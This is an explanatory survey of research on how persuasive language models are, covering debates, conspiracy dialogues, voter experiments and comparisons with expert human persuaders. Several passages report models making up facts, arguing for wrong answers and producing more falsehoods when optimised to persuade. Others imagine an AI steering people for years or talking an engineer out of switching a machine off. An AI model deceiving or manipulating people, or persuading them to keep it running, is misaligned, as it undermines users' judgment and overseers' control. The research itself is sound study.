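| D: engine | 5 | 6 | 45% |
| E: suspension | 5 | 6 | 45% |
| A and B | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| A, B and C | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| B and C | 4 | 1 | 80% |
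| All five | 1 | 1 | 50% |

B and C together are the only selection that sells the van. A seller who starts with A, the best single invoice, and keeps adding others never gets past 75 per cent. With five invoices there are 32 possible selections, including showing none, and the seller can try them all. Each further invoice doubles the number, so fifty invoices give more than a thousand trillion. But once somebody proposes B and C, checking that they work takes only one division.

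A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Wojtowicz proved that the persuader's problem is both in NP and NP-hard.

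The published proof has a gap. It starts from the problem of covering a set with pieces that do not overlap, but it only ensures that no element lies in all the pieces at once, and many pieces that meet this condition still overlap in pairs. The theorem still holds, because finding the fewest invoices that cover every part is a well-known NP-hard problem called set cover, and any set cover problem can be written as a persuasion problem about a van with enough parts and suitable probabilities.

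Wojtowicz suggests this is one reason people are open to persuasion even when all the facts are public. Ruth could have got every invoice from the garage, but she would have had to do the seller's searching herself to see what he had left out. The seller also needs to know Ruth's 13 stories, because a buyer with other worries would need other invoices, so knowledge of the individual would help. However, the theorem describes the worst case, for machines as well as people. If each fact counts for or against the claim regardless of what else the listener hears, the persuader can just mention the favourable ones. We can't tell from the theorem how many real arguments are like that.

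### Written arguments

In April 2024 Esin Durmus and colleagues published Anthropic's *Measuring Model Persuasiveness*, which compared arguments by people and by five Claude models. They chose 28 subjects on which few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim for each side. For each claim, three people competing for a bonus wrote supporting arguments of about 250 words, and the models wrote arguments of the same length. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument and rated their support again. The study had 3,832 participants.

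The human arguments moved readers most, but their lead over those of Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, was not statistically significant. Most readers changed their rating by one point or not at all. Each model wrote under four sets of instructions, and the set that produced the most persuasive arguments allowed the model to make up facts and sources.

As a check, the researchers also showed people arguments against undisputed facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found almost no change in their views. Opinions on topics like space policy may be less stable than beliefs about such facts, so some of the change on the real topics could come from answering twice. This would not affect the comparison between writers. The models had no information about their readers, so Claude 3 Opus came close to the human writers without that advantage.

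Within each class of Claude model, large or small, newer models were more persuasive than older ones. However, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) concluded that further increases in model size would add little to the persuasiveness of single messages. Under a logarithmic law, each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount of persuasiveness. The two findings are compatible because successive generations of Claude differed in their training as well as their size.

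### Messages written for one reader

Hackenburg and Margetts (*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, 2024) tested the prediction that personal knowledge makes messages more persuasive, with 8,587 participants and four political issues. Participants gave details about themselves and their politics, and a web application added these to GPT-4's instructions in real time so that it could write a message tailored to each person. Others read a message that GPT-4 had written without any personal details. The messages changed people's opinions, but the tailored ones were not significantly more persuasive than the generic ones.

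Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who had earlier run the Facebook advertising campaigns based on personality, warned against concluding that AI could not improve personalised persuasion. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They had tested one model with one way of prompting it, and thought their result might be a lower bound on what such systems could do.

Other experiments had found that personalisation made messages more persuasive. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, ran four studies on political advertisements fitted to readers' personalities. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, describe the gain in that work as slight. They report that Matz and her colleagues found a significant gain with messages that ChatGPT wrote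 for different psychological profiles. Salvi and his colleagues called the evidence on personalisation fragmented, and tested personalisation in live debates.

### Debates with GPT-4

The finished study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), had 900 American participants and 600 debates. Participants rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5, argued an assigned side for ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4, and then rated their agreement again. The propositions ranged from keeping the penny in circulation to considering race in college admissions. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

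GPT-4 with these facts did better than human debaters without them. It raised the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent by 81.2 per cent. Two equally good debaters would each win half of the comparisons that were not ties, which is odds of 1 to 1. Raising the odds to 1.812 to 1 gives

1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) ≈ 0.644,

so GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4 per cent of the comparisons in which the two differed. On the five-point scale, its advantage was about 0.36 points.

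GPT-4 without the profile raised the odds by 21.9 per cent compared with human debaters, while human debaters who had the profile did 15.7 per cent worse than those who did not. Both differences could have been due to chance. It therefore looked as if a machine could exploit a profile but people could not. However, the human debaters had only four minutes to read the profile and write their opening, whereas a good salesman may spend weeks thinking about a customer, so the experiment was a poor test of what people can do with personal knowledge.

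Testing the prediction about personal knowledge requires comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them. The original article reported a significant difference (*P* = 0.04), but the researchers had made a calculation error. The *Author Correction* (2026) gives *P* = 0.07 and withdraws the claim that the profile clearly helped GPT-4. The best estimate is that the profile raised the odds by 48.7 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.9 per cent to a rise of 127.6 per cent, so the six facts may have helped GPT-4 a good deal or not at all.

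The debate format also makes the results harder to interpret, because participants in every group except the one facing GPT-4 with the facts tended to move towards the side they had argued. People often persuade themselves when they have to defend a position, so part of GPT-4's advantage may have come from interrupting this. A group that rated the proposition twice without debating it would have helped to separate GPT-4's persuasion from participants' self-persuasion, but the study didn't include one.

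### Why the results on personal details seemed to conflict

The format is one possible explanation. The writer of a single message has to guess which detail about the reader matters and can't correct a bad guess, whereas a debater can see which points get an answer. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) tested tailored and interactive messages on controversial American issues. Neither was clearly more persuasive than a generic message, so a conversation doesn't guarantee that personal details will help.

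The strength of people's existing views might also matter. GPT-4 with the profile significantly outperformed human debaters on topics where opinions were weak or moderate. On the topics with the strongest opinions, its advantage was 64.2 per cent and not significant. The interval for that estimate runs from a 14.7 per cent fall to a 216.1 per cent rise, so the advantage could have been even larger there than on other topics. The results therefore do not establish that tailoring works only on people who have not made up their minds. The comparison also mixes the effect of the profile with every other difference between GPT-4 and a person.

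Sample size explains more. Salvi and colleagues had 150 debates of each of the four main kinds. Judging by the width of the confidence interval in the correction, their experiment had a four in five chance of detecting the profile's effect only if the profile raised the odds by more than 80 per cent. Hackenburg and Margetts had thousands of participants and could have detected a much smaller gain. GPT-4 beat people significantly with the profile but not without it. This doesn't show that the profile helped, because one result can be just significant and the other just short of it when the difference between them is due to chance.

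The profiles also contained only six demographic facts, and studies of digital twins suggest that such facts do little to distinguish one person from another. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that a demographic profile makes a model much more persuasive, but they did not test a model that remembers a year of someone's conversations.

### Conspiracy beliefs and the reasons people give for them

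A model can also get the information it needs to persuade people by asking them for it. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people who believed in a conspiracy theory to describe it in their own words and give the evidence that had convinced them. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to their evidence. A control group talked to it about an unrelated topic.

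The conversations reduced belief by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. It appeared even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and belief in conspiracy theories the conversation had not mentioned also fell. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of a sample of the model's claims as true and none as false.

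The 20 per cent fall is relative to where people started. Someone who began at 80 would typically end at about 64, still on the believing side of the scale. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist who studies conspiracy theories, pointed out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* that most participants still believed the theory afterwards. He compared such theories to junk food, which doesn't satisfy hunger, and thought the psychological needs behind the beliefs remained.

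*Science* later published *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, in which Phelan explains that the team had inconsistently applied its rules for screening participants, and that problems in the public dataset made some of the numbers hard to reproduce. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of the 2,190 first reported. The corrected data still showed the reduction of about 20 per cent, and it still persisted after two months.

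In these conversations GPT-4 Turbo tailored its answers much more closely than the models that received demographic profiles, because each participant had told it which argument they found convincing. It didn't need secret knowledge or inferences about personality. The experiment doesn't show how much the tailoring contributed, since everyone in the treated group had a tailored conversation. A good generic rebuttal might have worked nearly as well.

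Later work tried to find out what produced the effect. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, compared eight versions of the conversation and found that most of the changes made little difference. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested 955 people and found that the conversations also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human, so people were not simply deferring to a machine they considered neutral. The team also tried a version of its chatbot on people who held conspiracy beliefs about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025, within days or weeks of each event. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that the chatbot could weaken these beliefs too, although it had little published debunking to draw on.

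These experiments are good evidence that a model can change beliefs that many psychologists had considered resistant to argument. But the model was arguing for true claims. Convincing an engineer that a dangerous machine is safe may be much harder than talking someone out of the belief that the Moon landings were fake.

### Paid persuaders and false answers

In May 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues released the first report of an experiment comparing persuasion towards true and false beliefs. The revised version is *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions on general knowledge, optical and other illusions, and forecasts. Of the 888 quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Persuaders were randomly assigned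 to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when their partner chose the answer they had been assigned.

Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 67.5 per cent of the time and the human persuader's 59.9 per cent of the time. Because the computer picked the side at random, a quiz taker who ignored the persuader completely would have agreed with it about half the time. The effect is easier to see in the percentage of correct answers:

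| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Dahl's *M* for Claude was therefore about 0.12 when it argued for the truth and 0.15 when it argued for a falsehood, compared with 0.08 in both cases for human persuaders. Claude was about twice as good as paid members of the public at making others lose money, but most people still answered correctly when Claude tried to mislead them.

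Claude had no profile of the quiz takers, so this advantage did not come from knowing them better. It probably knew more about the questions. The rules forbade participants to search the web, and a person arguing that the wrong river is longer may struggle to think of a reason, while a language model can produce several at once. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and people about 14. It also used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and quiz takers complied more with persuaders who used them, so the researchers suggested that its confidence helped. This is only a correlation, and later experiments suggested that the volume of information was the main cause.

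Quiz takers grew more resistant to Claude as the quiz went on. Its lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question, to about 4 points by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Some quiz takers remained at least 80 per cent sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it, and their compliance then fell from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent. Compliance with human persuaders did not fall when the same thing happened. Perhaps people expect occasional errors from a stranger but not from a machine that sounds confident.

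This decline may matter more to the control claim than the size of the first effect. Someone who wants to steer a person for years has to keep persuading them, and these listeners became more suspicious within a few minutes. But a deceiver outside the laboratory could tell the truth for months and lie only when it mattered. The experiment mixed true and false answers at random, which is a bad way to keep a listener's trust.

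The result also depended on the model. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders from the first experiment, though it got more people to accept wrong answers (34.7 per cent against 28.2). The researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two experiments, so this comparison is weaker than the one with Claude.

Trivia questions also differ from most questions a would-be controller would care about. Few people would be embarrassed to change their minds about the length of a river in front of their friends. The volunteers also knew they were in an experiment, unlike the Reddit users on whom another team tested chatbots without telling them.

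### An average of seven studies

By 2025 readers could find support for almost any view of how persuasive models were compared with people. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, concluded that models had often matched or even exceeded human persuasiveness. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel combined the results of separate studies statistically in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (2025). They screened 112 records found up to May 2025 and kept the seven studies that compared models directly with people and gave enough data. These studies included 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants.

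They combined results from different scales using Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of individual scores and adjusts for small samples. The average was *g* = 0.02 in favour of the models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. On a 0 to 100 scale where individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, this is an advantage of half a point, which chance could easily produce.

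The average was close to zero, but the researchers estimated that about 76 per cent of the variation among the 12 results reflected real differences between the studies, not chance. An average can be close to zero even when models are clearly better in half of the studies and clearly worse in the other half. This average is therefore very little help in predicting whether a particular chatbot will outperform a particular campaigner.

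The studies had little in common beyond the comparison itself. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the others used GPT-4 or Claude. Seven tested a single message and five a conversation. Some measured whether people changed their answers, while others only asked how effective a message seemed. The human persuaders ranged from paid volunteers typing into a chat window to writers of official vaccination messages, and they were not equally hard to beat. Only one study, the debates with GPT-4, gave a model personal information, so the average is almost no evidence for or against the asymmetry argument.

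Hölbling and colleagues tested these differences in model, format and subject separately and found none significant. When they put all three into one equation, it accounted for about 82 per cent of the variation between studies, and conversations were much more persuasive than single messages. But the equation fitted six numbers to 12 results, and it also implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The researchers warn that it may fit chance patterns in the data.

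In the earliest studies, people were slightly more persuasive than the models, and the average rose to about zero as newer studies were added. Better models could explain this, but so could the shift from single messages to conversations. The average gives so much weight to GPT-3 that it is a poor guide to later systems, and the experiments in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* came too late to be included.

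## Large experiments with voters and expert persuaders, 2025 and 2026

Most of the early experiments were too small to separate the effect of a personal profile from that of a better model or a longer conversation. Four larger projects followed between December 2025 and the autumn of 2026. Researchers varied these features one at a time, tested chatbots on voters around real elections, asked people for signatures and money as well as opinions, and finally tested chatbots against professional persuaders.

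### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and persuaded people more than written messages did. A 200-word text by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points on the 0 to 100 scale, and a conversation with the same model moved people by 2.9 points more. Argyle and colleagues, with far fewer participants, had found no clear advantage for conversation.

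The researchers then changed the persuader in several ways and measured how much each change added to its effect.

| Change | Extra effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 release of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 release | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
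| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of only "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than later training. The two releases of GPT-4o were about the same size and differed in their later training, which OpenAI has not described in detail. That difference in training affected persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect to gain from a model built with a hundred times the computing power of the largest ones they tested. GPT-4.5, though much larger than GPT-4o, was less persuasive than the March release of GPT-4o.

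The researchers trained a scoring model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move the participant. At every turn, the persuader drafted several replies and sent the one with the highest score. This helped commercial models much less (0.6 points), perhaps because their drafts were too alike for the choice to matter. But it made a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Someone who wants a persuasive chatbot can therefore build one from free software, whatever rules OpenAI sets for its own models. Training a model to imitate the 9,000 most successful conversations had no clear effect.

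The instructions came in eight versions, most of which described a technique from research on persuasion. Asking for facts and evidence worked best. Two techniques tailored to the listener did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. These were moral reframing, which puts the case in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws people out about their experiences without judging them. The researchers warn that these techniques may work better for human persuaders than for machines, since listeners may not believe that a machine sympathises with them.

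The evidence on personal information is much firmer than in the earlier experiments. Researchers gave the models each participant's initial rating of the issue and their explanation of that rating. Some versions also used nine further facts, such as age and party, and the researchers trained some models on such personal data. Personalisation helped only slightly, adding an average of 0.43 points (95 per cent interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points without it. No personalisation method added more than one point in any of the experiments.

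### Persuasive models were less accurate

The facts-and-evidence instructions raised the models' claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes per conversation. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims under these instructions, compared with fewer than 10 under the others. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

The claims were often wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web access to check 466,769 of them, after confirming on a sample that its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 per cent of all claims as more accurate than not. For the March GPT-4o, the figure was 62 per cent when it was told to use facts and evidence and 78 per cent under other instructions. That is roughly 15 true claims and 10 false ones per conversation, compared with at most 8 and 2 under other instructions.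 A person asked for 25 facts about rent control will soon run out of facts they are sure of, and something similar may happen to a model.

The researchers estimate that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. About 30 per cent of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent across all conditions.

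The falsehoods do not seem to be why people were persuaded. A large Llama model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up, although this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims also added no persuasive effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, so inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims than a persuasive technique.

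Arguments built on accurate claims can also mislead by omission, as David Rand, a senior author of the study, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The seller of Ruth's van misled her this way with genuine invoices that would have passed a fact-check.

### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

Voters are harder to persuade about candidates than about most policy questions, because they have usually heard a lot about the candidates already. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* on the same day as the *Science* paper. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The model had instructions to remain respectful and factual and to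 fit its arguments to the political preferences each participant had described.

The conversations moved people two or three points towards the model's candidate. One of the researchers told Science in Poland that when the conversations were about policy, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters moved 2.3 points towards Trump. The publication adds that this is about four times the effect of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. These are ratings, however, and a shift of a few points may not change a vote.

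The effects were larger elsewhere. The researchers repeated the experiment with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, according to Scientific American. The average shift in the two countries was ten points, according to the website Brewminate. In Massachusetts, about 500 people shifted their views by more than ten points after discussing a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

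One possible explanation is that chatbots are more persuasive on subjects people know less about. By 2024 most Americans already knew a lot about Trump, while many Massachusetts voters had probably thought little about psychedelic mushrooms. Earlier research on campaigns also found that voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew little about. But Canada and Poland differ from the United States in many other ways, and three countries are too few to rule out those differences as the cause.

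About a third of the American effect remained after a month. This is fairly close to the result in the *Science* experiments, where between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

Participants in the voter study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). They could therefore be on their guard, and the model was mostly persuading rather than manipulating them. The experiment on chatbot transparency suggests that a campaign that hid its purpose might have been more effective.

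In all three countries, the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they supported the right-leaning candidate, despite instructions to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion can exploit imbalances in the models' knowledge. If so, a campaign could spread falsehoods through a chatbot without asking it to.

### Getting people to sign and give

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. The experiments measured whether people would sign petitions and give money, because people can change a rating without giving anything up. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition, for example to protect trees or to end the suffering of mother pigs. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation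 and pressed the final button.

In the first experiment, a conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points compared with the control group, so Dahl's *M* was about 0.13. Participants also gave the organisation about 8 pence more of their bonus. In the second experiment, which used newer models and instructions designed to get people to act, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 points, so *M* was about 0.20.

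The models and instructions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between attitude change and signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. The eight strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

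The result for facts and evidence is more convincing. Instructions to use facts and evidence were among the best for changing attitudes in both experiments, but in the second they came last of the eight for getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would sign added 21.2 points, and leading them from small commitments to larger ones added 20.6. A model that could choose freely among all the techniques did best, adding 23.7 points.

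Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not already supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who had. Getting people to sign a petition they already agree with counts as power in Dahl's sense, but it is much easier than getting them to sign one they oppose.

These actions also took little effort, and the researchers had paid the participants to sit through the conversation. They do not know whether AI could do as well at persuading people to get vaccinated or change their diet, both of which take more than a minute.

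### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders, which none of the experiments above did. It reported four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The 6,923 participants whose views the researchers measured did not know whether they were talking to a person or to one of six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers released the paper in June 2026 and later revised it, adding a follow-up survey from September and changing the title to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

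The researchers tried hard to make the human side strong. To find talented amateurs, they held a four-round tournament over three weeks for 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose by vote the policy positions they thought they could argue best, and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. The researchers also recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best performers among the tournament winners, debaters and canvassers won prizes of up to £1,000.

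| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Expertise helped, since the debaters were nearly twice as persuasive as ordinary people. But the AI was more persuasive than the debaters on all ten policy positions, and moved the people it tried to persuade by about 12.9 points on average.

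The researchers also estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments, because an average can hide a few exceptional persuaders. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's result in those experiments. Most people had too few conversations to be judged on their own, so the method pulls extreme scores towards the group's average, which could make an exceptional persuader look ordinary. Without this adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. If everybody had really been exactly as good as the AI, chance alone would have produced about 16.

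Clark, in *Import AI 462*, put the result under the heading "Superpersuasion", a word for persuasive ability clearly beyond that of the best human persuaders. The word fits if the comparison is limited to the people in this study and to text conversations between strangers. The researchers point out that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the groups they tested. The setting also put the human experts at a disadvantage. Canvassers, who normally talk to people, had to type, and none of the experts could paste in prepared text or start writing while waiting for the other person's reply.

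### Slowing the AI down

The researchers then invited the debaters to learn from the AI that had beaten them. Forty-three came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI, read its instructions, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any moment in those conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place.

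Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about half as many claims again, but they were only 1.0 point more persuasive, a gain that chance could explain. Compared with the AI in the same experiment, they had trailed by 6.0 points before the coaching and trailed by 4.1 after it. (The first figure is higher than the one in the table because the AI did better in that experiment than it did on average.)

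A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI answered in less than a second with 294 words. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore made some of the AI persuaders wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write about as much as a debater would. These limits completely closed the gap between the AI and the debaters.

Models are bad at keeping to a word limit, so the researchers reset the limit every day. Let *E* be the average length they wanted, *p* the share of the conversations already finished, and *m* the average length so far. The next limit was

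*L* = (*E* − *p* × *m*) ÷ (1 − *p*).

Suppose the target was an average of 51 words, and the AI had averaged 60 over the first half of the conversations. The new limit would be (51 − 30) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words, which would bring the overall average back to 51. In the actual experiment, the AI averaged 55.

The slowed AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters, who were among the best in the world, with a difference of 0.0 points and a 95 per cent interval from −1.7 to 1.6. It was still about twice as persuasive as an ordinary member of the public. The unrestricted AI beat the slowed version by 4.2 points, so the restrictions removed its advantage over the experts. Because the researchers restricted speed and length together, the experiment can't show which mattered more. Waiting a minute and a half may also have put some people off.

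### Why saying more persuaded people

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI had an advantage because it made more fact-checkable claims per conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in average effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between human and AI persuaders.

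The persuadees' own ratings support this. They rated the slowed AI 11.8 points lower than the unrestricted AI on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned from it. Their ratings of how well they felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell only about half as far. The slowed AI seemed more human to them, but this evidently did not make up for the missing arguments.

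Other explanations fit the results less well. In the earlier quiz experiment, Claude's confident wording seemed to account for part of its success. In this experiment, the AI used fewer words such as "completely" and "totally" than people did, and adjusting for them did not reduce its lead. In 71 per cent of their conversations, human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or sympathetic questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied on facts.

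Claim density does not fully explain the results, however. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to a debater's conversation, a 54 per cent increase, which implies a rise from roughly three to between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and did no better. The debaters either chose their claims more carefully or had some other strength that the count does not measure. The researchers also randomised the slowing rather than the number of claims, and the slowing changed several things at once.

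Nobody knows yet why making more claims would help. Each claim might add a little. A long list might make a case look strong, even to someone who doesn't read all of it. Or a persuader who makes many claims might be more likely to hit on the one that matters to the listener. In that case, making many claims would substitute for knowing the listener, because an AI that can cover nearly everything doesn't have to guess what the listener cares about, as a debater with time for only four claims does.

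Accuracy made little difference. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported in December that AIs persuade equally well when telling the truth and when lying. In the 2026 experiments, the number of accurate claims predicted 75 per cent of the differences in effect, while the number of all claims predicted 89 per cent, so the inaccurate claims seem to have contributed too. This evidence is indirect because the researchers did not randomly assign some people to receive true claims and others to receive the same number of false ones.

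People apparently could not tell true claims from false ones. The share of inaccurate claims a persuader made had almost no relation to whether the persuadee thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). A false figure for the cost of a policy looks just like a true one to someone who doesn't know the real cost. Persuadees also had little time to check, since 37 claims in 14 minutes leave about 23 seconds for each, including the time it takes to read and answer the messages. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, but persuadees had no good way to find out which kind they had.

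### Donations, and opinions ten months later

Because the petition experiments had shown that attitudes and actions can differ, Hackenburg and colleagues used real money in their last experiment. The people being persuaded received a £1 bonus and, after a ten-minute conversation, could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

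Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence, a lead of 14.7 pence. (The June version gave the lead as 10.8 pence, which is the figure Clark reports.) More people donated after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser, and those who donated gave more. Participants also rated the AI higher on every technique the researchers asked about, from stirring their emotions to helping them plan. The AI may have scored higher on all of them only because people who feel convinced think well of whoever convinced them.

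In September 2026 the researchers contacted the persuadees again. In the three experiments on attitudes, 2,782 people rated the same policy positions a second time, a median of ten months after the conversation.

| | Straight after | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

The AI's remaining effect was small but statistically significant, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.4 to 3.3 points. The human effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, persuadees received another £1, and having talked to the AI or a canvasser no longer detectably affected how much they gave.

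Most of the fading probably happened early. In the 2025 experiments, about 40 per cent of the effect remained after one month. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60 per cent a month, only about 0.01 per cent would have been left after ten months, but the researchers found about 14 per cent. The comparison is rough because the models and issues were different, but it suggests that most people drift back within weeks, while a few keep the new opinion or remember one good argument for it.

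Losing six-sevenths of the effect is a serious problem for anyone hoping to steer people over years. The obvious remedy is to talk to them again, but nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect, strengthen it or merely bore people. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions for future work.

### Knowing the subject and knowing the person

These experiments have strengthened the 2024 case that AI can persuade people, but weakened the explanation that it does so through knowledge of the individual. Slowing the AI eliminated its lead over the debaters, even though it had the same training and could read the same replies from the persuadee. In the 2025 experiments, giving models a participant's own reasons for an opinion increased their persuasive effect by about a twentieth.

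In these conversations, the AI's advantage in knowledge was mainly about the subject rather than the person it was talking to. Few people can recall as many facts about voting systems as a language model can, and fewer can do so in under a second. People have the same disadvantage with a well-prepared lobbyist, and they can partly make up for it by looking things up or asking another chatbot to argue the other side. Hinton may well be right that AI would be better than a person at manipulating someone if both could see the target's Facebook page, but this evidence suggests that AI might do nearly as well without seeing it.

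Knowing more about a person might still help an AI persuade them. The models in the 2025 experiments had only a short explanation and a few facts to work with, not years of somebody's messages. The experiments also measured the effect of personal knowledge on attitudes. The petition experiments showed that what changes attitudes may not be what gets people to act, and nobody has measured in the same way how much personal knowledge adds to signatures or donations. An AI trying to get an engineer to leave a machine switched on would need to influence what she does, and she would probably know more about the subject than most people being persuaded do.

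The people being persuaded were also volunteers in online surveys, paid about £12 an hour, and people who would refuse such a conversation might respond differently. All the conversations were written exchanges between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages from friends or doctors can be unusually effective because of the relationship, and that the AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people whom the listener already trusts. A sister who writes "don't sell the house" might be persuasive without making any claim that can be fact-checked.

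## Manipulation, deception and emotional dependence

The chatbots that beat champion debaters did so mostly by making more factual claims, which listeners could in principle have checked. Evidence of manipulation, which bypasses or exploits a person's judgment, has to come from elsewhere. There is less of it, and it covers very different situations, which include a chatbot whose owner has told it to push a product, one that has learned in training that flattery earns approval, and an ordinary chatbot whose user asks it to make her life decisions.

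### Chatbots told to sell

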